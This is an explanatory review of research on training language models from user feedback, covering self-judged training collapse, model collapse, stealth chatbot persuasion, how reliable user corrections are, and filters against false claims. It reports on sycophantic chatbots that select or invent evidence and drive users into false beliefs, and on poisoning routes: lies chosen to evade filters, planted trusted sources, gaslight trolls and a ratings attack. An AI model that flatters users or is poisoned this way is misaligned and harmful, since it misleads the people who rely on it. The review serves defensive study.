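Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran a complete loop in which small models worked by day and trained each night on the work a judge had accepted. The 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year, used Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. The study simulated the users and measured skill at tasks, not belief in facts.

In most runs, the smaller model shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. It attempted 30 requests a day, such as finding men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. A simulated user reacted to each attempt, and the judge decided which attempts the model should learn from. Regular exams on 50 other requests gave a score from 0 to 100. The first experiment compared four judges with no training at all, using five runs of each, though one self-judging run crashed:

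| Judge | What the judge used | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The store's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The user's reaction, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | The same, plus what the user said | 23.1 |
| No training | Nothing | 14.2 |

The self-judging models learned quickly and then got worse. By day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. By day 14 every model scored lower than it had on day 7.

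More time did not help. Kongsilp let five models judge themselves using users' words for a year. On average they peaked at 52 around day 6, were back at their starting score of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three at zero. A model trained on true outcomes scored 64 after two weeks and never fell below 55 after that. Redesigning the small set of extra weights that the nightly training adjusted did not stop the decline.

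Kongsilp then built a separate judge, a model that read the user's request and reaction but never saw the work. Its weights stayed fixed, so the shopping model couldn't influence it. With users who reacted plainly, models trained with this judge averaged 39.7 on day 14, compared with 16.1 for models that judged themselves.

With more realistic users, the second version of the judge sometimes mistook politeness for success. After a failed search for loafers, one user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this conversation its top score, and it became a training example. Three of the five models trained on one to three such conversations on their first night. They scored 0 to 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57.

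A third version first checked whether the reaction contained a clear verdict. In a test on recorded reactions, when users gave up or complained politely, it misread the reaction as success 1.0% of the time, down from 15.8%. Four of its five models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth fell to zero after learning on the first night from a single reaction in which the user politely gave up.

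The four successful models then declined, and by day 60 they scored between 9 and 22. Only 2–10% of their training examples were failures. But clear approval was rare, so they learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for models trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few examples caused the decline. Some earlier models had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

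Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, the share of failed attempts among a model's training examples had a correlation of −0.81 with its final score. This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The correlation also weakens to −0.61 without the runs trained on true outcomes, which had no failures among their examples.

Comparing the models by their first night is fairer, because they all started at about the same level. In the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven models learned from a failure that night, and six of them ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never learned from anything.

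The last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which the customer can't see the database that shows whether the work is done. Customers often sincerely thanked the agent for work it had not completed. The judge read their thanks correctly, but the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations the judge accepted. Over 30 days, the larger model's average score on all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4%. With training on true outcomes, the score still fell to 13%, possibly because most of the correct examples came from airline tasks and the model got worse at others. There were only three runs of each kind, so the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. On the airline tasks alone, the gap was wide, at 2% against 35%.

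A user who asks for Australia's capital without knowing it can't tell whether the answer is right, so a filter couldn't determine that from their thanks, even if it interpreted the thanks perfectly. A filter that checked the answer itself would avoid this problem.

The collapses would probably be smaller for well-known facts. The shopping models mostly learned, or forgot, to complete a purchase. They bought something on 19% of exam tasks before training, 99% after two weeks of training on true outcomes, and 4% after a collapse. A large model's preference for Canberra comes from far more training than that habit, so one bad example is unlikely to destroy it. The comparison between judges is also imperfect, because models trained on true outcomes got no second attempts at failed tasks, while the others did and also trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts.

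### Training on a model's own output

A model trained on chat logs can lose facts even if no user is mistaken, because much of the text in those logs comes from an earlier model. Researchers call the damage from repeated training on model-written text *model collapse*. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare information fades first, while average performance still looks stable, and later the output becomes narrower and less accurate.

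Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, treats the process as imperfect copying. The next version knows a fact if new human text supplies it, with probability φ, or if the old model passes it on, with probability g, and it is still true. If v is the chance that the fact has changed since the last version, the share q of such facts that a model knows follows

next q = φ + (1 − φ) × g × (1 − v) × q

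With φ = 0.1, g = 0.9 and facts that never change, q settles at about 53%. If a tenth of the facts change between versions, q settles at about 37%, and the model gives outdated answers to some of the others.

People mention Canberra so often that new text will almost certainly include it, but they may seldom mention a particular drug interaction. Rare facts are therefore most at risk from collapse, while popular misconceptions put at risk the facts that many people discuss and get wrong.

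Le tested the idea on simple models that predict each word from the two before it, starting with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations of training on their own output, only 20% of the original rare words remained in the training text. Adding 10% new human text in each generation raised this to 49%, and using half new text raised it to 86%. Selecting ordinary-looking text made the loss worse. When Le kept the samples to which a reference model assigned the highest probability, only 2% of the rare words survived, compared with 20% when Le kept a random half of the samples. A company that cleans its chats by preferring typical text could likewise lose rare facts faster.

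Le took a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters and trained it on its own output for ten generations, restarting from the original weights each time. At the end, 59% of the rare words remained in the training text, compared with the 33% predicted from word frequencies alone. The model probably recovered some of the missing words from its original weights, which supports the idea that restarting from the same base protects earlier knowledge.

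On a set of 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between generations, models that inherited the previous version's weights gave more outdated answers than those that restarted. When the facts stayed the same, inheriting the weights helped the models remember them. Inherited weights could therefore help a model remember Australia's capital but make it slower to learn who won the latest World Cup.

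Keeping older text in the training data can prevent collapse. When Le kept all the earlier text alongside the new, no rare words disappeared, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues had earlier found that accumulating data prevents collapse. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) followed two small models through four generations of training on the previous generation's answers and found no uniform decline across its measures. A model trained on chats alongside a large store of older text is therefore unlikely to suffer a general collapse, but it could still lose some rare facts.

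The supply of new human text may shrink as people rely on models. Le applies Rogers' paradox, a 1988 result about populations in which some people learn for themselves and others copy. People switch to copying until it leaves them no better off than learning for themselves. Suppose that learning for themselves always gives the right answer but takes effort equal to a fifth of the answer's value. People would then keep switching to the model until it was right only 80% of the time, and at that point some of them would still have to find answers for themselves.

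### How models affect what users later claim

The toy model kept the share of mistaken users fixed, but an assistant can change it. If the assistant persuades people that Australia's capital is Sydney, later users may repeat the error in their chats and approve of answers that contain it. The same feedback corrects the mistake if the assistant persuades people that the capital is Canberra.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far a chatbot can shift opinions in everyday use. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage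 point of support for a specific proposal. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against other participants' views moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The chatbot raised basic income, the subject of its hidden arguments, in only about 3.4% of conversations. Of the people it was meant to persuade, 40% never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added news stories and conversation starters to encourage it. Those who did were not much affected, perhaps because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument. Users in this group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

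In the toy model with k = 4, suppose that 15% of users believe Sydney is Australia's capital. Adding one percentage point would keep that share below the 20% threshold, so the false answer would continue to decline, but adding 21 points would take the share well above the threshold. A wrong capital mentioned in passing in a holiday itinerary is like the hidden arguments and may persuade few people. A direct answer to someone who asks for the capital is closer to the open conversation, though without the arguing. Opinions on a policy may also be easier or harder to change than beliefs about a capital.

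Some effects on users last long enough to show up in later chats. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot present social media favourably to people paid to discuss it. Their attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. None of these studies recorded what people later told a chatbot about the same subject.

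A sycophantic chatbot could make users more certain of whatever they already suspect. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly logical user who starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user states a view, the bot replies with a piece of evidence, and the user updates on it as if the bot had picked it impartially. When the bot always chose or invented whatever best supported the user's latest view, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. Warning users about sycophancy reduced the problem but did not remove it. The same was true of restricting the bot to true evidence, because it could still choose which truths to mention.

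These simulated users never fed anything back into training. Qiu and colleagues model the whole loop, in which an AI learns from everyone's beliefs and everyone learns from the AI. Each person also makes new observations of their own. But people treat the AI's view as independent evidence when it already contains theirs, so the group counts the same evidence again and again. For one AI and N − 1 people, Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a wrong value if

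(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. With 100 people, it is enough for both to be above 0.1. Past this threshold, the recycled evidence multiplies with each round while new observations only add to it, so the random errors in the earliest observations never wash out. The threshold resembles the conditions in Hardt's model and the toy model, where an error also grows or shrinks depending on what one trip round the loop multiplies it by.

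The theorem puts no lower limit on the size of the error, so the group could settle very close to the truth. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from humans work against lock-in.

They then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run on a small GPT model, discussing four contentious questions from Reddit. The agents consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On every question, their views converged near one extreme. This shows how copies of one language model influence each other, but people may well change their views less easily.

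Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat's records of real conversations. They found that the trend in the variety of users' ideas about morality, politics and religion turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new GPT version replaced an old one. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers tracked the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

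Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. A fall in variety doesn't mean that users made more false claims. They suggest that companies with their own chatbots run randomised experiments, which could separate the effect of a new version from other changes that happened at the same time. To study a factual belief, a company could give some users the new version and others the old one, and later compare how often each group says that Australia's capital is Sydney.

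## How often are users right, and can a model tell?

A company could keep its model from learning users' mistakes by never training on what they say, but the model would also miss corrections it can't get any other way. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often users are right when they dispute an answer, which nobody has measured directly for factual claims. The closest evidence, from conversations with older models, suggests that users dispute correct answers almost as often as incorrect ones.

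### What users know that a model does not

A person with the problem in front of them can easily spot some errors. In one exchange quoted in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT gave the mean of a set of scores as 11. The student correctly asked "isnt it 12.167?", and ChatGPT apologised and corrected itself.

Programmers have a further advantage because they can run what the assistant writes. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that developers agreed to share. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The researchers did not check how many of these complaints were right. But developers saved only 59% of the agents' code to their projects, so much of the dissatisfaction was probably real.

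Even someone who runs the code can miss an error that doesn't stop it from working. When agents had written nearly all the saved code, it introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. So when a developer accepts code without complaint, that doesn't show the code is sound, just as thanks from the simulated customers didn't show that an agent had finished its task.

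Users also know their own fields. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations by hand. Twelve replies made factual claims, and nine of the twelve contained at least one error. One user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another dismissed correct answers about covid vaccine safety as propaganda. In two cases, the user preferred the reply with the most mistakes.

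People have some sense of when they are right. In *ChatBench* (2025), users who were more confident about a question were more likely to answer it correctly without AI. A confident correction may therefore deserve more attention than a hesitant one, although the person who called the vaccine answers propaganda was presumably confident but still wrong.

Finally, users hear about events after a model's training data ended. When the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it within hours. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The model's training data stopped in September 2024, and a user who corrected it would have been right.

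Two days after the raid, journalism researchers asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR blames the earlier mistake on inconsistent decisions about when to search. For major news, an assistant can often confirm a user's report by searching. Users have more to add about things few websites cover, such as a small museum that changed its opening hours this morning.

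### Does feedback lead to better answers?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the value of feedback on errors they had planted. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions on subjects such as programming and mathematics, and had another model damage each answer in four ways: swapping cause and effect, deleting an essential detail, replacing a name or number, and reversing a piece of logic. In one example, the model removed the word that limited a database command to deleting inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account.

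The model that planted the errors also wrote short replies in the style of a hurried user. Two other models, one large and one small, then revised the flawed answers with or without this feedback.

| Feedback | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Points out the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
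| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample, so small differences between rows may not mean much. The pattern is still clear, especially for the smaller model. Even a bare "wrong" helped, because it prompted the model to look for an error. All the feedback was true by design, so the experiment shows only what a model can do with a correct complaint.

Real feedback also helped, raising the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But those cases came only from the 47.9% of feedback judged relevant to all users, and their scores were much less reliable than those for the planted errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the automatic scores agreed with human annotators at 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations.

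Developers often use an AI judge to decide which of two answers is better, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that such a judge often failed to recognise the better revision. They selected real cases in which the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue and the one made without it had not, then showed the judge both revisions but not the feedback. The judge preferred the revision that had resolved the issue in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's.

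Style seems to be part of the reason. Revisions made with feedback changed more of the content, while those made without it more often improved the tone or formatting, which the judge tended to favor. When the judge compared an original answer with a damaged but otherwise nearly identical copy, it chose the original at least 96% of the time.

But the 34% figure may exaggerate the problem. A revision that followed a user's false correction could count as a fix, so a judge that correctly preferred Canberra to Sydney as Australia's capital might be marked wrong. The planted errors are better evidence because the right answer was known. On those errors, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 81% of the smaller model's cases but only 55% of the larger model's.

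*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), an earlier study, reported less encouraging results. For prompts where users had complained about the reply, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers, one using the complaint and one from scratch. A reward model preferred the answer that used the complaint 48% of the time when the model was given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it was not.

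They also trained two models with 7 billion parameters, separately on answers written from scratch and on answers that used the user's complaint. When the complaints came from WildChat, training on the answers that used them raised both models' scores on a set of 80 short questions but lowered their scores on longer questions from real users. On the longer questions, Mistral-7B scored 51.7 after training on the answers written from scratch and 31.8 after training on the others.

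Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback looked unhelpful in this earlier work because the judging was biased against it. That could explain the 19%, since a judge that hasn't seen a complaint can easily miss that an answer addresses it. But the two studies also had different designs. Liu and colleagues compared feedback with a fresh start and kept complaints about one person's wishes, while the later study compared two revisions of the same flawed answer and tried to remove such complaints.

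Biased judging is a less convincing explanation for the fall in Mistral-7B's score, because the test questions contained no complaints for a judge to overlook. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess what users left unsaid may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. The later study shows that feedback helps to repair the answer it refers to, but because no models were trained, it does not show how much feedback helps the next version of a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on real follow-up messages and found modest gains.

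Praise can mislead in a different way. Liu and colleagues found that people testing rival chatbots on a public website often praised a model for going along with an inappropriate request. A developer who rewarded replies just because users praised them would encourage the model to go along with such requests.

### How often are corrections true?

Neither study measured how often users' factual corrections are true. Researchers have mostly checked what assistants say. *WildClaims* (2025), for example, contains 121,905 factual claims that the assistant made in 3,000 WildChat conversations. There is no similar collection of users' corrections, checked and sorted by subject, so nobody knows whether users are more reliable about medicine than about geography.

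The nearest measurement comes from *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), which looked at WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly disagreed with something the user had said. Another model judged whether the assistant was right. Among users who replied, 19.3% pushed back when the judge considered the assistant right, and 23.8% when it considered the assistant wrong. At these rates, about seven in ten objections would have been to a position the judge considered correct.

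That estimate depends heavily on the judge. A second model labelled about 150 of the conversations, and by its labels users pushed back 14% of the time when the assistant was right and 27% of the time when it was wrong. Only about four in ten objections in that sample were to a correct position. A position could also count as wrong because the assistant had refused a request without good reason, which isn't a factual error. All these users had also taken a side before the assistant disagreed, unlike someone who asks for Australia's capital with an open mind.

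Experiments with simulated users may make users' objections look more accurate than they are. When Huang had a GPT model play the user in the same conversations, the model disputed 21% of the assistant's correct positions and 49% of its incorrect ones. It sometimes corrected the claim it was supposed to defend. *SWE-Together* (2026) reports that users correct weaker coding agents more often, but its users were also simulated.

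Learners on Duolingo, a language-learning app, can report that a translation the app marked wrong should have been accepted, and staff and volunteers review the reports. About 10% of reports were correct in the account of a system introduced in 2019, and Duolingo's *How user reports improve course content* gives about 15% for reports of this type. People who use an assistant in their own profession would probably be right more often, since they know their subject better than learners know a new language.

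Ranking Duolingo answers by how many learners had reported them put a correct report above an incorrect one only about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Many learners make the same mistake, just as many people think Sydney is Australia's capital. A system that also used the wording of each answer did better on every course.

Duolingo explains that most reports are wrong once a course has matured, because the biggest gaps have been filled and learners keep sending reports. The same could happen as language models improve. If w is the share of a model's answers that are wrong, a the chance that a user disputes a wrong answer, and b the chance that a user disputes a right one, then

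share of objections that are right = w × a ÷ [w × a + (1 − w) × b]

The table applies this to Huang's rates and to an invented group of experts who dispute half of all wrong answers but only 1% of right ones.

| Answers that are wrong | Ordinary users' objections that are right | Experts' objections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 27%, roughly as in Huang's sample | 31% | 95% |
| 10% | 12% | 85% |
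| 2% | 2% | 51% |

Real users might dispute a better model less often, which would reduce the fall in the share of objections that are right. But a model trained to accept every correction would replace more right answers than wrong ones whenever fewer than half the objections were right. At Huang's rates, about 45% of the model's answers would have to be wrong before it replaced as many wrong answers as right ones.

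An average over all subjects could also mislead the company. Users might be mostly right about their own code but mostly wrong about vaccines, in which case the company should use their corrections about code and ignore those about vaccines. To find out how often users are right in each subject, it could have specialists check a random sample of corrections.

### Corrections that a model cannot check

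We can use the same rates to work out how much a model should change its mind when a user objects. An objection multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by a ÷ b, which is about 1.2 at Huang's main rates and 1.9 at those from the second set of labels. If a model favours Canberra over Sydney by 30 to 1, it should still favour Canberra after one user disagrees, by roughly 24 to 1 at the main rates or 16 to 1 at the second set. For a well-documented fact, the model should give far more weight to what it already knows than to the objection.

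A model's training data may contain nothing that helps it judge a claim about a recent event. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, to rate the believability of claims about events after its training data ended. On a seven-point scale, it rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones on average, but only 0.28 points higher for claims where it reported having no factual basis.

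A briefing on common persuasion tactics, with a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false, widened the smaller gap to 1.66 points. In a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap on such claims grew from 0.88 to 1.96. A model can learn something from how a claim is written. But GPT-4o wrote all the false claims in the experiment, and a sincere user who writes "No, it's Sydney" uses no tactic a model could notice.

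Tests on professionally checked claims give conflicting results on how much a model's lack of recent knowledge matters. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% on older claims to 49% on newer ones. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), it rose from 73% on claims from before the end of the model's training data to 80% on later ones. Such scores depend on how many of the claims are false. If most of the new claims are false, a model can score well by doubting everything, but it would then also reject true claims, such as the report that Maduro had been captured.

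A model also tends to judge poorly where it answers poorly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had their larger model judge the smaller one's revisions. It picked the correct revision 88% of the time for errors it could fix without help, but 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, who found that AI judges tend to overrate wrong answers when they have no correct answer to compare them with.

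The 72% is still well above chance, and many corrections are easier to check than to come up with. A model that miscalculated a mean can redo the calculation when a student questions it. It can also run a program that a developer says is broken, or search for news of Maduro's capture. In these cases the company doesn't have to trust the user, because the objection only has to identify what the model should check.

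User corrections are difficult to judge when the information isn't in the model's training data and the model can't look it up. Suppose a pharmacist tells an assistant that a manufacturer has just changed the recommended dose of a drug, before any public source has reported it. A patient who has misread a leaflet makes the same claim about another drug. The pharmacist's message is more useful for training the next version than any correction the model could have confirmed itself, but both messages sound plausible and contradict the training data. If the company trains on both, the model learns a false dose for the patient's drug, but if it rejects both, as a verifier that relies on the old model's knowledge probably would, the model keeps giving an outdated dose for the pharmacist's.

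## Which filters keep false claims out, and what else do they block?

Some filters keep out nearly all false claims, but they also reject most of the true claims that a model cannot confirm. A model that has learned that Canberra is Australia's capital cannot, on its own, tell a user's mistake from a real change of capital, because both contradict what it learned. Outside evidence can separate the two, as long as nobody has faked it.

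### A stream of true and false claims

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, compared several filters on the same task. Three small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, read short claims in batches of 16 and trained on the ones that passed. In the fullest version of the experiment, the stream contained four kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Number | Should the model learn it? |
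|---|---|---|
| True facts about invented people, such as their profession | 400 | Yes |
| Lies about invented people | about 85 | No |
| Lies about real facts the model knew | about 85 | No |
| Genuine updates to real facts the model knew | 100 | Yes |

The researchers call all the false claims lies, but nothing in the text of a claim showed whether its author meant to deceive, so the filters would treat a sincere mistake the same way. The "genuine updates" were also false rewrites of known facts, but the researchers treated them as true and supplied trusted sources for some or all of them.

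### Choosing surprising claims

Training on something a model can already predict is mostly wasted effort, so some recent methods choose the examples that surprise it most. The surprise of a claim is

surprise = −(1 ÷ n) × Σ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. Metales and Grabenheinrich kept claims that scored above 1, which for a one-token answer means a probability below about 37%. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.90 and Sydney 0.03, and each name is one token. "Canberra" scores 0.1 and "Sydney" scores 3.5, so the filter discards the correct claim and keeps the false one.

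After learning this way, the smallest model asserted 99–100% of the lies about known facts and 68–86% of the lies about invented people. In a separate comparison, a learner that picked claims by surprise learned 99.5% of the lies about known facts, while one that picked the same number of claims at random learned 88.9%. About a quarter of the claims each learner trained on were lies, so picking by surprise did not favor lies in general, but it did ensure that the model trained on lies about things it knew.

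### Testing for damage after each batch

The researchers had intended a different check to be the main safeguard. After each batch, they tested the model on up to 200 facts it had already learned. If its preference for the true answers had fallen too far, they undid the whole batch.

This check slowed learning without filtering out lies. With a simulated judge that was right 70% of the time, the check undid about 38 batches per run, discarding true claims along with the lies, and the share of new facts learned fell from 67% to 40%. Lies still made up about 15% of the claims the model learned, the same as without the check. The test contained only facts unrelated to the lies, and a lie barely changes a model's answers about such facts.

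### Asking a verifier

A *verifier* is a person, program or model that judges whether a claim is true before a developer trains on it. Penalising a model for agreeing with false claims also requires a verifier. With a perfect verifier, the smallest model learned 86% of the new facts and kept 98% of its old ones. When Metales and Grabenheinrich used simulated verifiers that were right 60–90% of the time, the model learned nearly every lie the verifier approved and very few that it rejected.

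Real judges made a different kind of mistake from the simulated ones. The real judges were phi4, with 14 billion parameters, and a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The table shows the share of each kind of claim that they accepted.

| Kind of claim | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that contradict a known fact | 5.9% | 4% |
| Lies about people the researchers made up | 0.5% | None |
| New facts, source shown | 99% | 65% |
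| New facts, no source | None | None |
| Updates, source shown | 30% | 40% |
| Updates, no source | 4% | 1% |

Both judges kept false claims out mainly because they rejected so much. A pharmacist's report of a new dose, made before any public source had it, would fall in the fourth or last row. A larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behaved similarly in an earlier test. It approved about 2 of 170 lies but rejected about half of the 390 true claims, almost exactly the half that had no source.

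The fifth row is the most surprising, because the instructions told the judges that any source they saw was correct. They apparently relied more on their own knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in models that grade answers. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a reply to mark. The judges were supposed to follow the reference, even when the researchers had replaced it with a plausible wrong answer. On science questions, the swap lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 99.1% to 77.1%, but GPT-5's only from 99.4% to 98.1%.

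A stronger verifier may therefore accept far more genuine updates than phi4 did, but it would still need a source for any new claim it couldn't check by other means. A verifier that follows whatever source it sees is also more easily misled by a fake one, so GPT-5's tendency to follow sources would be a weakness if users could supply them.

### Comparing claims with what the model already believes

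A cheaper filter needs no judge. It measures how strongly a claim conflicts with the original model's own answer:

gap = surprise of the claim − surprise of the model's own answer

Metales and Grabenheinrich held back any claim with a gap of 6 or more, meaning its tokens were typically at least 400 times less likely than those of the model's own answer. With the smallest model, this filter caught 76% of the lies about known facts but also held back 27% of the true new facts. It was no better than guessing at detecting lies about invented people, because the model had no beliefs about them. Running the filter before a judge cut the number of claims the judge had to check by 43%, but left about 180 claims per run needing some other kind of review.

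The filter could not separate lies from genuine updates. It held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the updates. Its *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen lie has a larger gap than a randomly chosen update, was 0.53, and guessing would give 0.5.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, proved a limit that helps to explain this result:

false claims accepted + genuine claims rejected ≥ 1 − δ

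Both terms on the left are shares, and δ measures how much the two kinds of claim differ in the features the filter uses, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Their proof concerns filters on an assistant's memory that use only a claim's source and when the user last confirmed the old belief, but the reasoning extends to other features. In Metales and Grabenheinrich's experiment, the filter accepted 23% of the lies and rejected 75% of the updates. These total 98%, compared with the 100% expected from accepting or rejecting claims at random.

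This result was almost inevitable, because the researchers made the lies and the updates the same way. Real updates have more features that distinguish them from lies. For example, a model may have learned that football champions change every few years and capitals hardly ever do, so it could assign a higher probability to a new champion than to a new capital. The score of 0.53 is therefore probably too pessimistic for ordinary news.

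The filter may do worse on common misconceptions than the experiment suggests. In the example above, "Sydney" has a surprise of 3.5 and "Canberra" 0.1, so the gap is only 3.4 and the false claim passes. Many people make this mistake, so it appears often in the model's training data and the model doesn't assign it a very low probability. An attacker with access to the model can look for such claims. Only 23% of the lies about known facts had gaps below 6, but when an attacker submitted just those, 11.5% got past both this filter and phi4, compared with 2.6% of unselected lies. The popularity of a misconception could have a similar effect, even when the users who repeat it aren't trying to get past the filter.

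### Requiring a trusted source

Metales and Grabenheinrich then let through claims that conflicted with the model's beliefs if the same claims appeared in a trusted source. These claims skipped the judge, which might have rejected them despite the source. The results below are for the smallest model, with sources for half of the true claims and a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time.

| Filters | Updates learned | New facts learned | Lies per 1,000 claims learned |
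|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90% | 81% | 44 |
| Judge and conflict filter | 24% | 60% | 32 |
| Judge, conflict filter and trusted sources | 62% | 72% | 24 |

The gain was larger with a real judge. With phi4 alone, the model learned 19% of the updates and 23 lies per 1,000 claims. Adding the conflict filter and trusted sources raised the share of updates learned to 47% and cut the lies to 9 per 1,000.

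In these runs, the researchers had given none of the lies a trusted source. When they then planted matching sources for 10% of the lies about known facts, the number of lies per 1,000 learned claims rose from 23 to 35, still below the 41 for the simulated judge alone. With sources for 30%, it rose to 65, so adding the source check was worse than using only the judge. Old sources reduced the share of updates learned, which fell from 63% to 48% when 30% of the sourced updates came with a page that still gave the previous answer.

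A developer would therefore need sources that the people making the claims cannot edit. An official register might qualify, but a travel blog that calls Sydney the capital of Australia would not, even if its author is sincere.

Accepting true updates also caused some forgetting. Models that learned most of the 100 updates kept 91–93% of the known facts that never appeared in the stream, compared with 97% for models that learned few of them. So even when a filter correctly admits users' corrections, training on them can weaken a model's other beliefs.

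### Filtering people as well as claims

A developer can also judge claims by who makes them. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested ways to separate helpful users from trolls. They trained a small classifier on 200 messages labelled safe or unsafe. Each simulated user supplied about ten messages, and half the users were trolls who reversed most of their labels.

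The filters trained models on part of the data, used them to predict the labels in the rest, and looked for labels that didn't match the predictions. Some filters removed individual messages with suspicious labels, while others considered how often each user disagreed with the predictions.

| Filter | Errors with ordinary trolls |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 19% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious messages | 12% |
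| Remove all the trolls' false labels (perfect knowledge) | 8% |

Looking at the user's whole record helped because a troll usually misbehaves more than once. But the filter also removed some honest labels, which raised the error rate from 4% to 5% when every user was helpful.

None of the filters helped against "gaslight trolls", the researchers' term for users who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter, and most of the filters raised it to between 28% and 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters failed partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind for the models to learn from.

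A shared misconception could defeat these filters in the same way, even if nobody is trolling. If most ratings on the capital of Australia favour Sydney, a model trained on them will predict that people prefer Sydney, and the filter will treat a vote for Canberra as suspicious. Users' records won't help much, because someone who rates 20 answers and gets only the capital wrong has an error rate of 5% and looks reliable.

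Xu and colleagues filtered BlenderBot's real ratings by removing those from users who disagreed too often with the predictions. This raised a reward model's agreement with paid workers only from 80.7% to 82.0%, still well below that of the model trained on paid judgements.

#### Caps on one user's influence

The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* needs one person to submit many ratings, so a limit on each account would make it harder. A mathematical version of such a limit comes from research on privacy. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) aims to train models so that altering all of one user's contributions hardly changes the result. This property, *user-level differential privacy*, requires that for any outcome of training

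P(outcome with the user's data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome with that user's data altered) + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the δ in the memory theorem, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. The guarantee weakens quickly when several users make the same claim. For a group of k users, e^ε becomes e^(kε), and the allowance for failure also grows. If ε is 1, one user can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the allowance, but for ten users the limit is about 22,000 times. The guarantee offers no useful protection against thousands of people who each say once that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

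Both caps and troll filters require the developer to know which messages came from the same person. A company that removes users' identities before training, as Anthropic does with rated chats, would have to apply these filters first or keep an anonymous label for each user.

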